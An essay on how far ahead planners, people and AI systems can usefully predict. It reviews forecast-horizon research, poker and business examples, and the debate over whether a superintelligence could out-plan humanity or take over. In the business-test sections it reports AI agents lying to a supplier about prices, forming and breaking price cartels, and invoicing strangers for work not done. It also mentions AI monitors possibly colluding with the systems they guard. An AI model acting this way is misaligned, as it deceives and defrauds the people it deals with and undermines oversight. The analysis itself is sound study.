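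Replanning works only if the planner notices a mistake in time to correct it. A shop can reverse a price cut the next morning, but a government that has relied on an ally's promise may not learn that the promise was worthless until an invasion has begun.

### How far ahead to look

Sometimes looking further ahead wouldn't improve a decision, even with perfect forecasts. Operations researchers usually call a planning period a *forecast horizon* if it is long enough that nothing after it can change the decision the planner has to make now. *How long is long enough?* (2024) applies the idea to energy storage. If a battery owner will certainly sell everything at tomorrow evening's peak price and start again from empty, next week's prices can't affect whether to charge tonight. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses a similar measure, the length of lookahead beyond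 which more information adds no profit. Much ordinary business also needs only a short lookahead. For example, a shop ordering this week's milk doesn't need to know what its rival will charge in spring.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that looking further ahead can also make a plan worse. The planner chooses an action in each situation and collects rewards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor γ. The planner in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and two when γ = 0.5. Jiang and colleagues let the planner use a smaller γ to make its plan than they used to judge the result.

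If the planner knew exactly where each action led, a smaller γ could never improve the plan. But it has to estimate this from a limited number of trials, and the further ahead it looks, the more its choice depends on those estimates. At γ = 0 it takes the largest immediate reward, so if it knows the rewards and there are no ties, its policy (the rule that gives an action for every situation) doesn't depend on the data. Jiang and colleagues proved that the number of policies that could turn out to be best never falls as γ rises, and that near γ = 1 almost all policies could be best. With ten situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies could then be best.

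Choosing among hundreds of policies using little data leads to overfitting, which is also why some stock-market patterns disappear right after the period in which they were found. Suppose a shop has one simple plan really worth $1,000 and a thousand elaborate plans worth nothing, and its estimates of each plan's value are typically off by $1,000. The best-looking elaborate plan will seem worth about $3,200, so the shop will almost certainly choose it over the simple one.

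Jiang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the loss. Let *g* be the γ used for judging, *R* the largest possible reward in one step, *n* the number of times the planner has tried each action in each situation, and *M* the number of situation–action pairs multiplied by the number of policies that could be best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

(*g* − γ)*R* / ((1 − *g*)(1 − γ)) + (2*R* / (1 − γ)²) √(ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n*)

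The left-hand term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches *g*. The right-hand term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows quickly with γ, since 1/(1 − γ)² is 4 when γ is 0.5 and 100 when γ is 0.9. Quadrupling the data halves this term. The total is usually smallest at an intermediate γ, which rises as the data accumulate.

The limit is nearly useless as a numerical estimate, because with *g* = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 the left-hand term alone is 98*R*, and the most anyone could lose is 100*R*. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten situations and two actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour to learn from. They judged the plans with *g* = 0.99, but the γ that worked best for planning was on average between 0.4 and 0.65. In effect, the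 best planners looked two or three steps ahead instead of a hundred. Looking further ahead became worthwhile when the planner had more data.

Those problems probably make the best horizon look shorter than it usually is. Each action leads at random to one of five situations out of ten, so its effect soon fades. Planning with a short horizon would lose more reward in a problem where an early decision closes off options for years. Jiang, Singh and Tewari examined this loss for accurate models in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* and found that it depends on the structure of the rewards and of the transitions between situations.

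The same pattern did appear in a more demanding test, in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. The planner had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

A planner can find a suitable horizon by building a model from part of its data and testing the resulting plans in a model built from the rest. In the random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. The horizon can also vary between situations. The planner in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) looks further ahead when its model's errors build up slowly. Similarly, a shop might plan its rent years ahead but its response to a rival's discounts only a week ahead.

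People also limit how far ahead they look. If a rival has three possible replies each turn, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of 20 replies. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, reviews experiments on how people cope with so many possibilities. In one, people traced the most rewarding path through a pattern of disks scrolling down a screen, and they preferred looking less far ahead to calculating less precisely. In a game of four-in-a-row, experts planned more deeply than novices. One theory is that people search a few steps ahead and then rely on habit to judge how good the resulting position is. This theory assumes that searching deeper makes the judgement more accurate and that the only drawback is the extra time it takes. If Jiang and colleagues are right, people with a poor model of their opponent have another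 reason to stop early.

### Plans that need less foresight

In some games, a player can do well without predicting the opponent. Suppose a poker pot holds $100, and one player is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. That player can bet $100, and the opponent can then call or fold. The table gives the bettor's average winnings.

| Bettor's strategy | Opponent always calls | Opponent always folds |
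|---|---|---|
| Bet only the strong hands | $100 | $50 |
| Bet every hand | $50 | $100 |
| Bet the strong hands and half the weak ones | $75 | $75 |

The strategy in the bottom row earns $75 whatever the opponent does, and no strategy guarantees more. The other two earn $25 more if the bettor predicts the opponent correctly and $25 less if not. Acting on a prediction is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and even then the opponent may notice and change strategy.

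In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. It did so by approximating, for the whole game, a strategy that does not lose on average whatever the opponent does. It did not need to predict how any particular professional would play.

The guarantee applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Most dealings between firms or governments aren't like that. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the safe choice is to defect, which guarantees a payoff of 1 but gives up any chance of the 3 that each player would get if both cooperated.

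A planner can also rely less on prediction by paying for the freedom to change course. Suppose a shop can rent its premises for five years at $10,000 a year, or one year at a time at $12,000. It earns $25,000 a year before rent, but only $5,000 a year if a rival opens across the street, which could happen only at the end of the first year. Over five years, the long lease makes $75,000 without the rival and loses $5,000 with it. Yearly rent makes $65,000 without the rival, and if the rival comes, the shop can close with the $13,000 it made in the first year. The long lease is better on average if the chance of a rival is below about 36%. The owner therefore only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that figure, and when it is close, the wrong choice costs little on average.

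Contracts can make other people easier to predict. A supplier that can break a promise without penalty may do so whenever a better customer comes along, so the buyer has to guess what other customers will offer. If breaking the promise costs the supplier $5,000, the buyer only needs to know that better offers are rarely worth that much more. Promises without such penalties are less useful for prediction. States kept only about half of their alliance commitments in the wars that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann studied.

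A planner can also try to change what others do. A shop owner who fears that a rival will open across the street could rent the empty premises there. The owner would still have to predict whether the rival would open next door instead, but that is easier than predicting whether and when the rival would have come.

### AI agents in games and business

The board game Diplomacy was an early test of planning among people who negotiate. Seven players bargain in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Each turn, it predicted everyone's likely moves from the board and the conversations, chose its own moves and wrote messages to match. After the moves were revealed,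 it made new predictions and a new plan.

Newer AI agents can complete much longer tasks, but this doesn't mean they can predict further ahead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour time horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes, and it can run its program, read the error message and try again. Most of these tasks involve software rather than agents that change their plans in response to the model's. A ten-hour time horizon therefore doesn't indicate that the model can predict what a competitor will do ten hours from now. Conversely, predicting that someone will be at work on a Wednesday in ten months takes only a moment.

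Running a business is a better test, because suppliers, customers and rivals all respond. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they promised or go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

By September 2026 the best result was an average of $15,515, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much, though this is not a score that a person achieved. According to Andon Labs, the most successful models worked at a steady rate all year and got good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. A model can do both without knowing months in advance which supplier will fail.

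Some models influenced their suppliers by lying. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda. The current supplier actually charged $1.35 and had already refused to go down to $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented quote. GPT-6 Astra got a high score without ever lying.

Andon Labs also had three of the models compete at one location. The table shows their average year-end balances.

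| Model | Alone | Against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three earned less in competition, but price wars would reduce profits even if the firms predicted each other perfectly. The one that planned best alone also planned best in competition.

Earlier contests showed that agents may break an agreement that nothing enforces. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, says GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 per drink, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

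A rival's past behaviour was an unreliable guide once its developer had released a new version. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it every time and never took part. A competitor that expected the new model to join a cartel because the old one always had would have been wrong in every game.

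Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a vending machine simulation even though it knew how the simulation worked, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model remembered a paper about the test and took a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints for traps. It was partly right, since the test's designers had planned for both. But it also bargained weakly, and it missed wholesale prices because it placed only small orders.

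In late 2026 Andon Labs tried the same thing with real customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. They had to deliver within 24 hours and could not approach strangers to sell to them. These are the averages from the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

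| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

*AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) describes fifteen real businesses run by AI agents. They made twelve sales in 77 hours, and none made a profit. A business that spent nothing would have beaten them all. GPT-6.2 Astra reached this conclusion itself and won by spending little, although Andon Labs thought the conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge most businesses, and twelve sales are too few to tell a bad idea from bad luck. Still, the agents that spent more expected customers to come, and almost none did.

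Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test, in which seven models each had $300 and 72 hours to run a business. None earned anything. Almost all chose to sleep most of the time. One invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices.

Reports on AI-run shops are mixed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is favourable, but it appeared soon after the Stockholm café opened. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a newspaper's account of a store that had no customers and was losing money fast. It also mentions an earlier AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock.

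## Would a more intelligent agent see further ahead?

The AI agents in these tests ran their businesses badly, but more intelligent ones may follow. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that a future system is unlikely to out-plan humanity as easily as a chess program beats an amateur, because nobody can see far enough ahead to plan that way, however intelligent they are. People who worry about losing control of AI often imagine a system that could.

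### The case for diminishing returns

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and countries contain many agents who affect each other and are hard to predict, so the whole behaves rather like a chaotic system. (They don't claim that it meets the formal definition.)
2. Beyond some horizon, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule.
3. Long-term strategy, such as a plan to dominate a market over a decade, needs forecasts beyond that horizon.
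4. Superior intelligence therefore adds little to long-term strategy, although it adds a lot to work that someone can check soon afterwards.
5. People will have AI tools for the short-term work.

If this is right, an AI with long-term goals would have no great advantage over people with good AI tools. Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that such an AI could exist and could far surpass people in many fields. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They think an AI engineer might be far better than a human engineer, but an AI chief executive would be only slightly better than a human one, if at all. They count designing a bridge as short-term work because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it, but nobody can properly test a ten-year corporate strategy without carrying it out.

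An invented example shows how an advantage in intelligence can fade. Suppose a firm has two possible strategies. A good forecaster can identify its current strategy 95% of the time, and an excellent forecaster 99% of the time. Each year there is a 30% chance of an unforeseeable upset, after which any forecast is right half the time.

| Years ahead | Coin toss | Good forecaster | Excellent forecaster |
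|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 81.5% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 51.3% | 51.4% |

At ten years, the excellent forecaster is hardly better than the good one, and neither is much better than chance. This result depends on the 30% chance of an upset each year. If a more intelligent agent could foresee or prevent two thirds of the upsets, it would still be right 67% of the time at ten years. Barak and Edelman in effect assume that it couldn't, and much of the dispute is about that assumption.

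### Swedish executives

Barak and Edelman also cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that compared men's scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests with their later careers. The table gives average cognitive scores in standard deviations above the mean.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
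| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman say that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of cognitive test scores. The average head of a large company is only at about the 80th percentile. They also find it implausible that firms would pay their current executives so much if they could do much better with cleverer ones.

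The table supports their argument less than it first appears to. Heads of large companies score almost the same as lawyers and judges. Among chief executives, scores rise with firm size, and running a larger firm presumably means planning for more people and further ahead. If intelligence mattered less for that kind of planning, we might expect scores to fall with firm size.

Selection on several traits would also lower executives' average intelligence. Suppose that success as an executive depends equally on a number of independent traits, such as intelligence, charm, stamina and luck, and that the best 1 person in 1,000 gets the job. If intelligence is the only trait, the chosen executives will average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. With four traits they will average 1.7, and with sixteen about 0.84, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies. Yet in this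 model an extra point of intelligence is just as useful to a genius as to anyone else. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) similarly suggests that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful skills, such as charisma, would produce the same data.

The sixteen-trait model partly supports Barak and Edelman's argument. An AI that was average in the other fifteen traits would need to be more than 13 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence to match the typical successful candidate. But a very capable AI would probably be above average in some of those other traits too, such as stamina.

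### How close people are to the limit

Taken literally, the argument implies that people are already about as good at long-term strategy as anything could be. Critics on LessWrong, where Barak and Edelman also posted their essay, found this hard to believe. One compared the head of Amazon, who might read a thousand pages of reports in a day, with an AI that could take in tens of millions of times as much, including what each customer did on the website. The critic argued that either the extra information would be useless for making decisions, or the human executive would end up approving whatever the AI analysts recommended.

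Barak replied that they were claiming only that an AI executive would not dominate a human one the way a chess program dominates a human player, not that people were superior to AI. He thinks information processing isn't the main limit on a chief executive or a president.

Another objection is that the same reasoning would rule out much human planning, since plans need predictions and the world is chaotic. Yet people have planned and carried out Moon landings. Barak and Edelman therefore need a reason to think the limit lies just above human ability rather than far above it. They acknowledge that better technology has made weather forecasts much more accurate, so simple rules must once have matched forecasts at ranges where they no longer do.

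AI Impacts uses "headroom" to mean the gap between human skill and the best possible skill. Tic-tac-toe has none, because almost everyone learns to force a draw. There is a lot in chess, where programs have beaten the best human players since 1997. Pinball has little when a player must predict more than a few bounces off the disks, because errors grow about fivefold with each bounce.

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some of the things people care about are more like pinball than chess. They define a superintelligence as an agent with any amount of intelligence, memory and computing power that must still obey the laws of physics. Even this agent starts with small errors, which in a chaotic system soon grow large enough to make its forecast useless. AI Impacts mocks stories in which an AI says something to its keeper, this slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next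 person, and a long chain of such effects ends with the AI in control of a deadly factory. No intelligence could predict every step in such a chain.

AI Impacts nevertheless thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong that people with limited AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People do badly at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. Finding the best simple rule and knowing when to apply it can also take a lot of skill. In this version of the argument, the benefit of *extra* intelligence falls at long horizons but need not reach zero.

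A more intelligent agent could also surpass us in ways other than foresight. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion clever, conscientious people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be an extraordinarily powerful rival even if it were no better than we are at predicting next month's weather.

### Predicting people in order to persuade them

Chaos might protect someone from an AI that tries to manipulate them by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that works best. AI Impacts argues that where the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would diverge from the original within about a second. People predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, and AI Impacts suggests that such rough methods may be close to the best available. It proposed checking how well the most effective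 human brainwashing works, but had not yet done so.

This is weak protection, because it is still unclear how much the chaos in nerve cells affects what people decide, and because a manipulator doesn't need to know exactly what anyone will do. If a fraudulent message fools 1% of readers, sending it to 10,000 people will produce about 100 victims, even if the sender can't predict who they will be. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about persuasion for a different reason. They argue that a person's greater intelligence is of limited help in getting a bone from a dog. As a critic answered, people are still much better at this than other dogs are, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

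### Growth that doesn't settle down

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The weather varies within limits, so long-range forecasts approach the usual climate, and simply predicting that climate works as well as any other method. Wealth and technology have kept growing and are still far from any physical limit, so forecasts of them don't approach a fixed average, and a better planner could gain an advantage. For example, a firm that grows by 7% a year will be 76% larger after 30 years than if it had grown by 5%, while an unusually warm day makes no predictable difference to the weather 30 years later.

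Barak answered that one can split the future into a trend and a chaotic remainder. A simple rule captures the trend, and in the long run the remainder is only noise. Complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so simple ones should predict better at long horizons.

Errors in the data affect some complex rules much more than others. Suppose a forecaster has eleven yes-or-no facts, and the record of each is wrong one time in ten. A rule that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even will give the same answer as it would with accurate records only 54% of the time, because a single error reverses it. A rule that goes by the majority uses just as many facts, but will give the same answer about 80% of the time. An intelligent forecaster who knows that the data are noisy can choose the second rule.

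Kosoy wasn't persuaded either, and replied that fast processes steer slower ones. On this view, a planner can start from the slow changes it wants and work back to the faster steps that would cause them. Predicting a trend is also different from knowing how to change it. It's easy to extend a line on a chart of economic growth, but a firm can't use that line to decide which invention to work on.

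### Winning without a long plan

An agent might also beat its rivals without planning far ahead. Suppose two players each have 50 coins and bet one coin at a time until one of them has everything. A player who wins 51% of the bets has an 88% chance of taking all the coins, and one who wins 55% has a more than 99.99% chance. The game lasts about 1,900 bets on average in the first case and 500 in the second, but the player never has to predict more than one bet ahead.

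Critics suggested that an AI might act similarly, breaking into computers, earning money and collecting resources useful for almost any goal, without knowing at the start how it would use them. A small lead in prediction can also be decisive. For example, an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may be able to choose when to fight.

Barak answered a similar point by saying that an AI that seeks power but plans no better than people would add one more power-seeking actor to those the world already has. Barak and Edelman also expect the AI's human rivals to have equally good short-term tools. If both players in the coin game have the same tools, each has a 50% chance of winning.

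The outcome then depends on whether people can trust those tools. If AI systems are much better than people at short-term work, people will need AI to guard against other AI, and the AI guards might help the system they are supposed to stop. Kosoy pointed out that even a short-term task can be difficult to specify. "Prevent biological attacks", for instance, is much harder to turn into a test than "make this program run faster". Barak and Edelman hope that people can check an AI's reasoning even when they couldn't have produced it, since verifying a solution is often easier than finding one. This is hard to do for a strategy whose benefits appear only after ten years, as they acknowledge when they say that users would have to trust an AI executive blindly.

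### Avoiding or controlling the chaos

The other common reply to Heninger begins with his observation that good pinball players keep the ball away from the disks. An intelligent agent can choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable, as a farmer who can't forecast rain can build a reservoir. Someone with a superintelligent adviser would ask it for plans like this rather than a forecast of next month's weather.

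Control can also replace long-range prediction. Rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, though they would have to adjust their efforts every day. Suppose errors double daily and a controller can bring them back to one unit each morning. The error then never exceeds two units, but it reaches 1,024 if the controller loses contact for ten days.

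Unlike a pendulum being held upright, other agents may notice an attempt to control them and resist it. They can make small interventions useless by correcting for them or by choosing at random. The controller then needs frequent contact with them and enough power to overcome their resistance. Intelligence might help it get both, but forecasting skill alone would not be enough.

### The chess engine

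A more intelligent agent is sometimes harder to predict in detail but easier to predict overall. The usual example is a chess engine, as in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An amateur playing Stockfish 17 can't predict its moves, since that would take at least as much skill at chess as the engine has, but can be almost certain that the engine will win.

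The amateur can predict the result without predicting the moves because a great many different sequences of moves end with Stockfish winning. To forecast the result, they only need to know that the engine is trying to win and is much better at chess than its opponent. Under the Elo rating system, for instance, a player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score about 99% of the available points. When a move surprises the amateur, they learn that they had missed a possibility in the position, but they have no reason to expect a different result.

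If Anyone Builds It applies this to AI systems acting in the real world. As they get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goal.

This works only when intelligence makes a large difference to the result. The best possible tic-tac-toe player can't beat a competent child, and the cleverest person in a casino can't expect to win at roulette. Barak and Edelman agree that AI is far better than humans at chess, but they deny that running a company for ten years is similar, so the chess example can't settle the disagreement. The observer also has to know the engine's goal. Someone who doesn't know an AI's goal can predict only that the AI will achieve it.

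An advantage for people with AI tools can be short-lived, as it was in chess. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess engines regularly beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, arrived, presumably because the human partners would have nothing to add.

### Rivals who react

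Extra intelligence could even make an agent's results worse. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual way of building AI as solipsistic, because developers train and test a system on a world that doesn't react to it. Once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it, and the patterns it learned may disappear. In one of their scenarios, rival booking systems make false reservations to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables.

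Trivedi and colleagues call a strategy "self-undermining" if changes that would improve its results on past data make its actual results worse. Acting more aggressively would benefit an agent if nobody else changed, but others react. They show that the harm from these reactions outweighs the benefit when the reactions are strong enough, provided that the others respond as well as they can, adjust smoothly and harm the agent by adjusting.

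Suppose a trader has found a pattern that would have earned $10 per unit in the past. As others copy the trade, the profit per unit falls by $1 for each unit the trader buys.

| Units traded | Profit on past data | Profit after others react |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 | $16 |
| 5 | $50 | $25 |
| 8 | $80 | $16 |
| 10 | $100 | $0 |

A trader who relies on the past data will keep buying and end up with nothing, while one who understands the reaction will stop at five units and make $25. So intelligence still helps if the agent can use it to predict the reaction.

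Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more intelligent agent would see further ahead. There are no past data on a world that contains such an agent, others may react to its predictions about them, and there are too many participants to model. If the agent models rivals who are modelling it, it has to stop the chain somewhere, which Trivedi and colleagues think means treating somebody's behaviour as fixed again.

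The lack of past data seems to me the strongest of these reasons, but it isn't decisive. Reactions alone don't make prediction impossible, since a pollster who knows how voters will react to a forecast can sometimes publish one that comes true. The trader could also learn how the market reacts by buying one unit, then two, and watching the price. Trivedi and colleagues note that people and institutions can take months or years to adapt, while an AI developer can change a system in days. They treat this as a source of instability, but it might also let an AI exploit one pattern and move on to the next before anyone caught up.

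Reactions can also benefit the agent. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating with each other. Each program gains from how the others have adapted, while customers pay more. Rivals frightened of a powerful AI might also give in rather than resist.

Their position paper draws its evidence mostly from markets, online platforms and earlier experiments, not from a test of whether more capable agents predict reactions better. They add that open societies let people challenge important decisions, so an AI that imposed its choices would lack legitimacy even with perfect foresight. This is a good reason not to give an AI control, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the AI could predict.

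### Facts that nobody has collected

In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency two years later, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of adequate data, not randomness. Too many factors affect such outcomes, and people influence each other. In *Imperfect Oracle* (2025), he expects limits of this kind to last.

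Sunstein compares the question with an old dispute about socialism, in which critics such as Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather enough information to run an economy. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* gives his example of whether two people will fall in love, which could depend on that morning's weather or on something that happened in childhood. He concedes that an AI that knew everything might predict even this. He also accepts that AI could give accurate ranges of probabilities for some complex events, and that these ranges may narrow as AI improves, though for some questions they won't narrow by much.

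He also cites the Fragile Families Challenge, whose predictions were for six years ahead and were compared with a baseline of the average outcome. The Regulatory Review describes them as only slightly better than chance, which is the wrong baseline, and wrongly says they were for the following year.

How much further ahead a more intelligent agent could see depends on whether chaos or missing data limits its predictions. In a chaotic system, making the data ten times more accurate extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time. If the problem is a fact that nobody recorded, one interview might supply it, and an AI that can talk to millions of people or read their messages could collect many such facts. This advantage would come from access as much as from intelligence. The AI still couldn't collect facts about events that haven't happened yet, such as an accident next year.

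Sunstein's examples also set a very high standard, because a forecast in 2006 could have been useful without making Obama's win certain. If most people gave him a 2% chance and an AI correctly gave him 10%, the AI would still have said that he would probably lose, but a bet at the odds implied by the 2% would have returned five times the stake on average.

### What has changed since 2022

Some newer results bear on the claim that simple rules predict best at long horizons. In Tetlock's long-range study, whose last forecasts came due in 2022, specialists on nuclear weapons still had considerable skill at 25 years, but nobody had much skill on border changes, so the horizon depends heavily on the subject. In forecasting deaths in armed conflict, a benchmark based on each area's recent record outperformed many research teams' models even within a year, as Barak and Edelman would expect.

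AI forecasters have caught up with human professionals on questions a few months ahead, after trailing badly in early 2025. Their progress could eventually show how close people are to the limit of what can be predicted. If AI systems keep improving in other ways but only match the best people at forecasting, that limit is probably nearby. If they become clearly better than people at forecasting, people were never close to the limit, at least at short range. Nobody has comparable results for forecasts ten years ahead.

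The comparison between the engineer and the chief executive has held up fairly well so far. AI agents can now complete long software tasks, but the best model in Andon Labs' simulated vending business earned only about a quarter of what the company thinks a strong human strategy could earn. Chaos doesn't explain that gap, because a human using that strategy would face the same suppliers and customers. Later models may close it.

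Barak and Edelman also expected training to become much harder as tasks grew longer. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent that acts at random will get through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it will rarely receive a reward to learn from. They wrote that this kind of training, reinforcement learning, had rarely succeeded outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it widely to train language models, which start with a lot of knowledge and so don't have to find the reward by chance. Training is still difficult for decisions whose results take ten years to arrive, because a developer can't wait for thousands of results.

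The assumption that people will have trustworthy AI tools now looks less secure. Vaid's experiments showed that cheating can spread from one AI agent to another, though some models resist it much better than others. A human executive with a team of AI engineers would need to know how well those agents resist cheating.
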